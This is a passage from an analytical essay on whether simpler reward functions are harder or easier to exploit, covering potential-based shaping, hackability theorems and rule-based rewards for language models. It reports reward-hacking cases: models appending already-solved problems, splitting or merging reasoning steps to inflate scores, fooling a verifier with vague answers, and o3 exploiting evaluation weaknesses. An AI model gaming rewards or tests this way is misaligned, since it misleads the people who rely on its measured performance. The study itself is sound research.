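The number of terms implies almost nothing about the other measures. Any reward can be written with one term if the designer defines a single feature to be the reward itself. Conversely, a designer could write a separate term for each of the 100 cells, which equals 1 when the robot is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The total reward is then 1 everywhere, which a program can compute in one short line.

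Sparse rewards are often readable, but so are some dense ones. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for easily understood versions of a reward. They treat sparsity as sufficient for readability but not necessary, and give the example of a readable dense reward that takes only two values, depending on which region the agent is in. A reward with a short description can still be hard to read, as the hash pattern shows.

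### Sparsity depends on the features, capacity on the class

Counting rewarded cells is the same as giving the reward one feature per cell and counting the non-zero weights. A designer could instead build the reward out of 100 wave patterns of different frequencies (a Fourier basis). This leaves the reward in every cell unchanged, but the chessboard now needs only 2 non-zero weights instead of 50, because it is a constant plus the fastest wave. The goal cell goes from 1 non-zero weight to 100, since producing a single spike takes all the wave patterns.

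Jenner and Gleave add that the useful kind of sparsity depends on how people will look at the reward. Having only a few rewarded transitions helps people who look at the rewards one transition at a time, while having only a few relevant features helps people who use saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that affect the reward.

Capacity is a property of the class, so a reward's capacity depends on which other rewards the designer could have chosen. The goal cell has a capacity of 1 in the table because the designer could have picked any other single cell. If the designer would have accepted any 0/1 table, the same reward has a capacity of 100. If the designer never considered any other reward, the class has one member and its VC dimension is 0, since one function can't give the same state both labels. The random table, the least orderly reward of the six, would also have a capacity of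 0, the lowest possible, if it were the only member of its class.

### Potential-based shaping

The rewards discussed so far encourage different behavior. The measures also disagree about rewards that rank all policies in the same order, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to use a formula to tell how exploitable a reward is.

Engineers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent that would otherwise rarely reach its goal, but these rewards can create a new exploit. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simpler version. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step in the right direction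 adds 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, which it can repeat indefinitely.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave its general form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. In place of V, the best return available from each state, the designer can use any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state:

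R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and has to pay it back on the way down. If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back costs 4. A trip forward and back now loses 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. (According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.)

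For example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and can step left or right. Stepping left from cell 1 leaves it in place. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The potentials are 2, 4, 6 and 8 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for cell 5.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 |
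| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 |
| 4 → 5 | 10 | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 |
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 6 = −2.4 |
| 4 → 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 8 = −2.6 |

The formula has gone from one term to three. The number of non-zero entries has gone from one in eight to eight in eight, and the robot now receives a reward at every step instead of once. The program has to include the potentials as well. But the returns barely change:

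| Behaviour | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to cell 5 | 7.29 | 5.29 |
| Step forward, step back, then walk straight to cell 5 | 5.90 | 3.90 |
| Go back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for ever | 0 | −2 |
| Push against the left-hand wall for ever | 0 | −2 |

Every return has fallen by exactly 2, the potential of the starting cell. To see why, add up the shaping payments along any path, with each one discounted as usual:

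(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) survives. Averaging over runs gives an equation that also appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

J′(π) = J(π) − the average of Φ(s₀)

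The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and their order stays the same. Hackability depends only on how the two rewards order policies, so shaping the proxy doesn't change it.

The argument holds only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of shaping. If cell 5 had a potential of −20, the reward for stepping into it would be −16. Walking straight there would then give a return of −7.83, so the robot would do better to push against the wall.

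Within this condition, the designer can make a reward look as complicated as they like. On the ten-by-ten grid, suppose reaching the goal cell ends the episode, and each of the other 99 cells gets a random 32-bit potential. The potentials take 3,168 bits and can be recovered from the shaped reward, so any program that computes that reward must contain almost all of those bits. A reward that took 6.6 bits to specify now takes over 3,000. The designer could even start from a reward of zero everywhere. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that shaping a constant reward produces rewards that vary from step to step, even though all policies remain equally good. Without the 10 for the goal, the shaped corridor still has eight non-zero entries, and every policy in it returns −2.

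Jenner and Gleave try to undo shaping by searching for the potential that makes a reward as sparse, or as smooth over time, as possible. They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 in the top right-hand corner, disguised by several kinds of shaping, one of them random. The search recovered something close to the original reward. It helped much less with rewards learned from simulated human preferences or from expert behaviour, which still looked noisy afterwards. They take this as a sign that the learned rewards contained real errors, since shaping alone couldn't account for the noise.

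### What shaping does change

The invariance argument covers the order of policies. It also covers how much harm a given policy does, because the true reward is unchanged. It doesn't cover how soon training finds a hack. Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make it easier or harder for a training algorithm to find a good policy, so an agent trained on R′ may behave differently from one trained on R.

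This difference comes from the learning process, not merely from real agents' mistakes. The catalogue by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues includes the Boltzmann-rational policy, a standard model of an imperfect agent that chooses an action less often the worse it is. Shaping leaves this policy unchanged too. According to the notes in *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora (2003) found that an agent can get the advantages of shaping by adding Φ to its initial estimates of how good each action is instead. Shaping then acts as a head start, which may help little. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that shaping sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally, though the potential-based terms tolerated rescaling much better than ordinary bonuses did.

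Shaping can also affect whether a reward counts as a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy. (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes their definition of hacking as less strict than the hackable pair.) In the corridor, suppose the original reward is the true one and the base policy walks straight to cell 5. If we raise the potential of cell 4 from 8 to 12, stepping into cell 4 gives a shaped reward of 4.8 and stepping into cell 5 gives −2. The shaped reward is lowest where the true reward is highest, so the correlation is negative and the shaped reward doesn't qualify as a proxy, even though it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

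### Why exploitability needs a second reward

If we first removed any shaping, as Jenner and Gleave do, and then measured the simplest reward that remained, all shaped versions of a reward would get the same score. But a reward for reaching the top right-hand corner would still score the same as one for reaching the bottom left-hand corner, even though only the first is useful to a designer who wants the robot in the top right.

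In the cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues, suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each clean room. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable even though its definition hasn't changed, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

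Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem showing that every reward with the same order can be made from the true reward by some combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. A useful, unhackable proxy is therefore the true reward in another form, and that form can be almost arbitrarily long.

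A measure of how a reward is written cannot by itself determine how exploitable the reward is. The reward has to be compared with the true reward, and even comparing them entry by entry can mislead. *STARC* gives the example of a reward scaled down almost to zero and its negative, which can be arbitrarily close together but order policies in opposite ways. The paper's distance measures remove shaping and scale before comparing rewards, and they give upper and lower bounds on how much true reward an agent could lose by optimising the wrong reward.

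Simplicity could still be a useful clue in practice if simple proxies tended to lie closer to the true reward or further from it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) provide a little evidence in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small random worlds, each with a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, and measured how far the true return fell from its peak as they optimised each proxy harder. The size of the fall had a correlation of 0.29 with the angle between the two rewards, a distance of the *STARC* type that is zero exactly when the policy orders match. Its correlation with sparsity was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. However, they made the true reward as sparse as the reward they mixed into it to make the proxies, so the experiment doesn't cover a sparse proxy for a dense true reward, which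 is what a designer has when most of what matters is missing from the formula.

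## The case that simpler rewards are harder to exploit

The best-known advocate of simple rewards for language models is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. When it trained its V3 model in 2024, it used rules to check answers wherever it could. A program compared the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or a compiler ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek considered such rules more reliable than a learned reward because they are hard to manipulate.

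### Rules instead of reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained its next model to reason at length. In mathematics, coding and logic, the reward is the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The format score depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen models hack them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Trained with only the rule-based rewards, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition.

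DeepSeek did use reward models for requests such as creative writing, where no rule can distinguish good answers from bad ones. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. But it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model rose while performance on Codeforces programming contests fell.

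DeepSeek attributes this kind of decline to biases and errors in the reward model. Performance on Codeforces could also have fallen because the reward left something out. None of the 66,000 pairs came from reasoning questions, so the helpfulness model had little basis for rewarding good programming.

DeepSeek argues for rules over learned reward models, but its rules aren't simpler by every measure. R1's rule-based reward has two terms, while a reward model gives a single score. When R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a term that rewarded the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance.

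Capacity is the measure that fits the argument best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists having no learned parameters among the advantages of rules. A network fitted to 66,000 comparisons has to estimate the score of every other answer, and training rewards the agent for finding answers that the network scores too high. An answer checker has the right answer to each problem, so it has much less to estimate. The guide adds that a rule is only as reliable as its correctness and coverage.

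*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still recommends "simple rule-based verifiers or test cases" for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has dropped reward models that output only a number. The model in training now judges answers itself, using rubrics. DeepSeek trains this judging along with the model's other abilities and describes the resulting scores as highly robust.

Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, combines three kinds of reward: rules, reward models that give only a score, and generative reward models, which use a language model to produce the evaluation. *GLM-5* (2026) describes rules as precise and interpretable, but limited to what a deterministic rule can express. It describes score-only models as more prone to hacking than generative ones, though the generative ones score less consistently. Shan and Shao also count Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among the production systems that seem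 to use rubric-like criteria, though the companies document this only partly. Laboratories that favour rules where they work therefore don't turn to the next simplest reward for other tasks.

### More terms, more to exploit

A separate argument is that every term in a reward adds something that can go wrong. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed even DeepSeek's format score, leaving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They call this reward optimal, "as minimal design leaves no room for potential reward hacking", and mention preliminary experiments in which complicated rewards were unnecessary and could leave room for hacking.

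Their 32-billion-parameter model did better on three benchmarks than one DeepSeek had trained from the same starting model, and it took a tenth as many training steps. It also learned the required format without a separate reward for it. The one remaining reward term still enforces the format, because the checker reads only the text between the answer tags and an answer anywhere else earns nothing.

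*RM-R1* (2025) also rewards correctness alone, and reports that adding a format score made no significant difference to performance. These results show that the extra term was unnecessary, but they don't show that it was dangerous. Better benchmark scores are also weak evidence that a reward is sound. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, which belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the models Hu and colleagues trained.

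A rule-based reward can still have several terms. *SRPO* (2025) uses rules specifically to avoid reward-model hacking, but its formula gives up to 1 for accuracy (0.2 for a partly correct mathematics answer), adds 0.2 for format and subtracts 0.1 for mixing languages. A wrong answer in the right format therefore earns 0.2, the same as a partly correct mathematics answer in the wrong format.

A short calculation gives the argument about terms a more exact form. Let X be the true reward of an answer and Z the error in the proxy, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Suppose both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and are independent. Among answers with a given proxy score, the expected true reward is

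proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

A high proxy score can come from a good answer or a lucky error, and the formula attributes the score to each in proportion to its variance. Suppose Var(X) is 1 and each term adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25. With one term, the factor is 1/1.25, or 0.80. With eight terms, the noise has a variance of 2 and the factor is 1/3, or about 0.33. An answer with a proxy score of 3 therefore has an expected true reward of 2.4 with one term and 1 with eight.

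This assumes that the extra terms contribute nothing except noise. If each term is instead a separate attempt to measure the whole true reward, and the designer averages them, the errors partly cancel out and more terms help:

| Number of terms | Factor if extra terms add only noise | Factor if each term measures X and the designer averages them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
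| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The figures in the right-hand column are correct only if the errors are independent. If the same judge marks all eight terms and makes the same mistake each time, the factor stays at 0.80.

Zhipu's results are closer to the right-hand column. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model to teach a model to follow instructions. The company credits this combination with reducing reward hacking, and saw no clear evidence of hacking in roughly the first 1,000 training steps.

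The formula also can't produce reward hacking as defined here. Even with a factor of 0.33, a higher proxy score means a higher expected true reward, though less than the designer hoped for. For the true reward to fall, some term has to be wrong in a way the agent can keep exploiting.

If each term has a 5 percent chance of containing such a flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flaw among k terms is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 5 percent for one term, 34 percent for eight and 64 percent for twenty. I think this makes the argument better than the noise formula does, because one bad term can be enough to ruin a reward.

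The argument for simpler rewards works best when the designer adds terms together, because the agent can then earn reward from a flawed term regardless of its score on the others. If an answer has to pass every check to earn anything, an exploit has to get past all of them, so an extra check can only make exploitation harder. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that had too few rules. A model was trained with a generative reward model, and no rule restricted its output to a single answer with nothing after it. The model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

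### Bonuses for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled near its start to collect a bonus for progress. Without the bonus, circling would have earned nothing. On this view, which measures simplicity by sparsity in time, a reward given only for finishing is safer because there is nothing to collect along the way.

Language models have exploited rewards for individual reasoning steps in a similar way. In *FAPO* (2025), researchers tried a reward equal to the proportion of steps that were correct before the first detected error. A ten-step solution with its first error in step seven scores 6/10. If the model writes only the six steps it is sure of and jumps to an answer, it scores 6/6. The model in the experiment learned to skip uncertain steps, and its progress stalled after early gains. The paper attributes this to "complex, fine-grained reward signals," which it says give models more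 opportunities to find shortcuts.

*ScalePRM* reports two opposite exploits. One version of the reward gave 40 percent of its weight to the average step score, and the model split easy operations into many tiny steps. If three steps out of four are correct, splitting each correct one into three raises the average from 0.75 to 0.9 without improving the solution. Another version divided the reward for each correct step by the number of steps, and the model put its entire solution into a single step so that the reward was divided by only one.

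These are good examples of agents collecting a bonus instead of doing the task, but sparsity doesn't quite explain them. The step-proportion reward in *FAPO* is one number for the whole solution, calculated as a single fraction, so it is simple by number of terms and could be given entirely at the end. It failed because it rewarded something other than solving the problem. Conversely, potential-based shaping gives a reward at every step and doesn't change how policies rank. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lack this form.

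The method that *FAPO* recommends also adds a term to the check on the final answer. This term subtracts 1 when a trained judge finds flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. In the paper's tests, this produced more correct answers than the answer check alone, and fewer of them rested on flawed reasoning.

### Rules that a person can check

People can also check a short rule by reading it before training starts. Anyone who reads the bicycle reward and asks whether it penalizes riding away from the goal will find the flaw in a minute. Nobody can check the billions of weights in a reward model this way. This argument depends on the rule being readable, and researchers hope for the same benefit from reward trees, which are learned rewards in the form of a few yes-or-no questions.

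A reward can have many terms and still be readable. *AutoRule* (2025) uses a language model to extract written rules from preference data and rewards answers for following them. Of the three baselines it was compared with, two began to get worse after step 52, while the third and the model trained with this many-term reward kept their high win rates. This is modest evidence, because each evaluation used only 128 examples.

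The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says rule-based rewards are inexpensive, interpretable and less susceptible to hacking because of their "simplicity and unbiased nature". Simplicity here could mean few terms, few parameters or a short rule, and each would need its own evidence.

The checker in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* is only two lines of Python, but it relies on a library called Math-Verify to decide whether the model's answer is equal to the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this decision is often hard to write as a rule, because the same answer can take many equivalent forms and a theorem can have many correct proofs. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* dealt with this by removing proofs and multiple-choice questions from its training data, so the reward's reliability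 came partly from the choice of problems.

Reading a reward rule may not be enough to spot how a model could exploit it, even when the rule's purpose is obvious. In *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), Zhipu describes a badly designed verifier that models learned to fool after more than 500 training iterations. Asked to count something, the model would answer "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the language model that checked the answer could accept it. Zhipu recommends testing reward code like any other software, with example answers from each subject. It also says coarse or incomplete rewards can cause such shortcuts, which is the opposite of the lesson Hu and colleagues draw.

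The same problem affects rewards based on unit tests, the usual example of a simple reward for coding. The rule "1 if all the tests pass, otherwise 0" has one term, is given once and is easy to read. But to compute it, the designer needs a compiler or interpreter, a safe place to run the code, and the tests. For agent tasks, DeepSeek has built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once. By description length, a reward that depends on all this is simple only if the description leaves out the infrastructure.

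How exploitable the reward is depends mostly on the tests. If there are only three, a program that stores the three expected outputs gets full marks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes exploiting weaknesses in evaluation in this way as a persistent failure, and cites a report by the evaluator METR that OpenAI's o3 did it while being tested. A designer can make stored answers less useful by adding tests, including some with randomly generated inputs. The rule would still fit on one line, but the full reward would be longer and harder to cheat.

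## The case that simpler rewards are easier to exploit

A designer who adds tests to stop a model from storing the expected outputs is filling a gap in the reward. With only three tests, the reward depended only on how the program handled those three inputs, so the model lost nothing by ignoring all other inputs. People who think simple rewards are easier to exploit expect a capable agent to eventually sacrifice whatever its reward leaves out.

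### What happens to the attributes a reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim. In its model, the true utility U depends on L attributes of the world and increases with each one. Nobody can list all L attributes for the robot, so it optimises a proxy that includes only J of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

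If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher on the proxy, so it wouldn't have settled.

For example, suppose a robot has 8 hours a day to divide between four jobs in a care home: cooking, cleaning, laundry and keeping the residents company. It must spend at least 0.25 hours on each job. The true utility is the sum of log₂ x over the four jobs, where x is the hours spent on a job, so doubling the time for any job adds 1. The proxy is the same sum over only the jobs it includes.

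| Jobs named in the proxy | Hours for each named job | Hours for each unnamed job | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 7.25 | 0.25 | −3.1 |

Optimizing the proxy can raise true utility at first and lower it later. Suppose the robot starts with one hour on each job and four idle hours, for a true utility of 0, and the proxy includes only cooking and cleaning. The robot first puts the idle hours into those two jobs, which raises the true utility to 3.2. After that, it can spend more time on them only by taking time from laundry and company, and the true utility falls to −0.2 while the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a content recommender, where the designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community.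 True utility rises, levels off and ends up below its starting point, whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

Being at the floor isn't necessarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their own result "may not even be suboptimal". If the house rules guaranteed every job a full hour, a proxy that included only cooking would still leave the residents with a utility of 2.3. If the rules guaranteed only 1/64 of an hour, about a minute, the residents' utility would be −1.8 with three jobs in the proxy and −15 with one.

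A second theorem concerns how low the true utility can fall. For any utility level u, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the true utility to u or below, provided the floor of some unnamed attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every u exactly when, for each u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this condition means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

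Diminishing returns usually make this true. In the care home, cutting the time for company from 0.02 hours to 0.01 lowers the residents' utility by 1. Spreading the saved time over the other three jobs raises the proxy by about 0.005. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as trading arbitrarily large losses in the omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. But if an hour of any job were always worth the same to the residents, every division of the 8 hours would have a utility of 8, and a proxy that included one job would be as good as one that included all four.

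The model also assumes that every attribute takes resources to maintain. If doing the laundry made cleaning quicker, a robot rewarded only for cleaning might still do plenty of laundry, and the theorem would not apply. A more recent proof by Wang and Huang reaches a weaker conclusion. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises it as showing that an agent that optimises a fixed set of measured qualities must under-invest in the others, which need not mean reducing them to their minimum.

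### Naming everything with the wrong weights

In the argument from omission, a reward is simpler if it has fewer terms, or equivalently fewer non-zero weights. This seems to imply that a designer should keep adding terms until nothing is missing. The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out, although a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true utility.

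*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection by studying proxies that include every attribute but give them the wrong relative weights. Such a proxy can do as much harm as one that omits attributes. Suppose the care home's proxy includes all four jobs but gives cooking a weight of 29 and the others a weight of 1 each. The robot divides its time in proportion to the weights, spending 7.25 hours on cooking and 0.25 hours on each of the other jobs. It divided its time the same way when the proxy included only cooking, so the true utility is again −3.1.

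Their theorem concerns efficient states, in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the possible states are bounded and any efficient state has a true utility of η or less, then some proxy that includes every attribute will lead a strong enough optimiser to a true utility of η or less. If no efficient state has a utility that low, no such proxy will. Their example is a restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. For some choice of weights, it gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as it can.

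The theorem proves that bad weights exist, but not how often a designer would choose them. It would be strange to weight four equally important jobs 29 to 1, whereas forgetting one of them is an ordinary mistake. Still, the proxy with four terms and the proxy with one term have the same result, so the number of terms can't be what protects the residents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves show that a proxy with very few terms can work if people keep revising it. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of the shared resource. In each round, the person includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot must leave all the others as they are. Suppose the care home starts with 4, 2, 1 and 1 hours on the four jobs, for a utility of 3. The first proxy includes the job with 4 hours and one with 1 hour, and the robot evens them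 out at 2.5 each, which raises utility to 3.6. The next proxy includes one of the jobs with 2.5 hours and the job that still has 1, which raises utility to 3.9. Further rounds bring it as close as one likes to the maximum of 4.

Each proxy in this sequence has at most two terms. The difficulty now lies in requiring the robot to leave everything else alone, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call challenging to implement, because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. If the robot is free to waste resources, it can also do damage between revisions, and the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

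### Simplifying without changing the order

A designer can also simplify a reward by ignoring small differences. Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition of "simplification" that covers both this and some omissions. For a given set of policies, R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if, for every pair π and π′,

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), and

J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′),

and if R₂ also produces at least one tie that R₁ does not. A simplification may turn a strict preference into a tie, and that is the only change it may make.

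If the cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't, only one of its two unhackable proxies is a simplification. Rounding true values of 1, 1.5 and 2 to 1 each is a simplification, because all eight cleaning plans have different true values and the proxy only gives some of them equal value. Leaving out the kitchen when all three rooms are worth 1 is not a simplification, because the true reward values a clean attic and a clean kitchen equally, while the proxy ranks the attic higher.

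According to Skalse and colleagues, a proxy reward for this house can safely omit rooms as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than the least valuable room it includes. If the house has ten equally valuable rooms, the designer can omit only one. A proxy that rewards cleaning just eight of them is hackable, because it ranks cleaning one of those eight above cleaning both omitted rooms.

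Random behaviour makes things even harder. Suppose a robot on a line can move left, stay or move right. The true reward is a bell curve, and the proxy rounds it to a step function that is 1 in the middle of the line and 0 further out. The robot is at B, just inside the step. A is on its left, outside the step, and C is on its right, nearer the peak.

| Next move | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
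| Go to A | 0.04 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0.32 | 1 |
| Go to C | 0.88 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 0.46 | 0.5 |

The proxy never reverses the order of A, B and C. But the coin toss has a higher true reward than staying at B and a lower proxy reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

The coin toss illustrates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. They proved that when an agent can act at random, a pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

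The proof is easiest to follow for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Scale each reward so that these policies score 10 and 0. Following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise scores 10λ on both rewards. If any policy scores differently on the two rewards, say 3 on the true reward and 6 on the proxy, compare it with the mixture that scores 4.5 on both. The mixture is better on the true reward and worse on the proxy, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore get the same score on both rewards, which makes the two equivalent. A longer argument covers agents whose choices depend only on the current state.

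The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. It does not hold for a finite set of policies. As long as those policies don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. There may be few such proxies, however. Skalse and colleagues looked at the four policies that involve no randomness in a world with two states and two actions. A reward function could produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings of these policies. Each of the 12 could be simplified by ranking one pair of policies equally, but never three policies at once.

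The theorem gives only limited support to the case against simple rewards, because it doesn't rely on any of the five measures of simplicity. A proxy with fifty terms that gets one trade-off slightly wrong is hackable in the same sense as a proxy with one term, so the theorem is a reason to distrust both.

It also does not measure the size of the loss. In the cleaning robot example with the kitchen left out, the true return is the proxy return plus whatever the robot earns in the kitchen, which is between 0 and 1, so raising the proxy can never lower the true return by more than 1. In the step example, an agent that starts outside the step and follows the proxy moves to a place with a higher true reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work could count only reversals in which the true loss exceeds some threshold ε.

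They conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is hackable with respect to people's broader values if those values are the true reward. Designers might hope to use such a reward without describing everything else that people value. Whether much harm follows depends on how far the agent can go in optimizing for the dishes alone. The care home model, with its shared resources and floors, is more informative on that question.

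### The complexity of human values

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more broadly that human values are complicated, so any short reward must be wrong about something. Here simplicity is measured by description length. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the argument with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that makes chosen outcomes more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. An explosion that throws her body into the street would achieve that goal perfectly.

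Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style article, divides the argument into three claims:

- Intrinsic complexity: what people value consists of many independent facts. The article quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and much else.
- Incompressibility: no short formula generates those facts. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no description that is much shorter, and past attempts to reduce all value to one thing, such as pleasure, have failed.
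- Fragility: a goal that is slightly wrong can lose nearly everything. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might produce none of the value instead of 95 percent of it.

Most long strings are incompressible because most are random, but human values came from evolution and culture, so a short program could in principle simulate enough history to arrive at something like them. Arbital concedes this and excludes such programs because they would take an absurd amount of computing and would create suffering creatures along the way. The second claim is therefore about description length with a limit on running time. It also covers only goals that someone writes out in full beforehand, because Arbital excludes rewards that tell the AI to find out what people want.

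Even if the first two claims are right, they show only that a short proxy differs from the true reward, not that it ranks any policies in the wrong order. The true reward may be long for reasons that don't affect how it ranks policies, such as random potentials added by shaping.

A short proxy can also be harmless even when the missing bits matter a little. Suppose a house has 100 rooms, and the true value of cleaning each one is a random number between 1 and 1.01, written with 20 bits. The true reward then takes about 2,000 bits. The proxy "1 for each clean room" takes hardly any, and it gives almost every room the wrong value. But if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one, because cleaning more rooms is always worth more than cleaning fewer. If the robot can act at random, the proxy does rank some pairs of plans in the wrong order,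 as the theorem requires, but choosing the worse plan loses at most 1 out of a total of at least 100.

Compare an example from Cross and colleagues, in which an AI controls two railway switches. Of the four settings, one makes the trains crash.

| Setting | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
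| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

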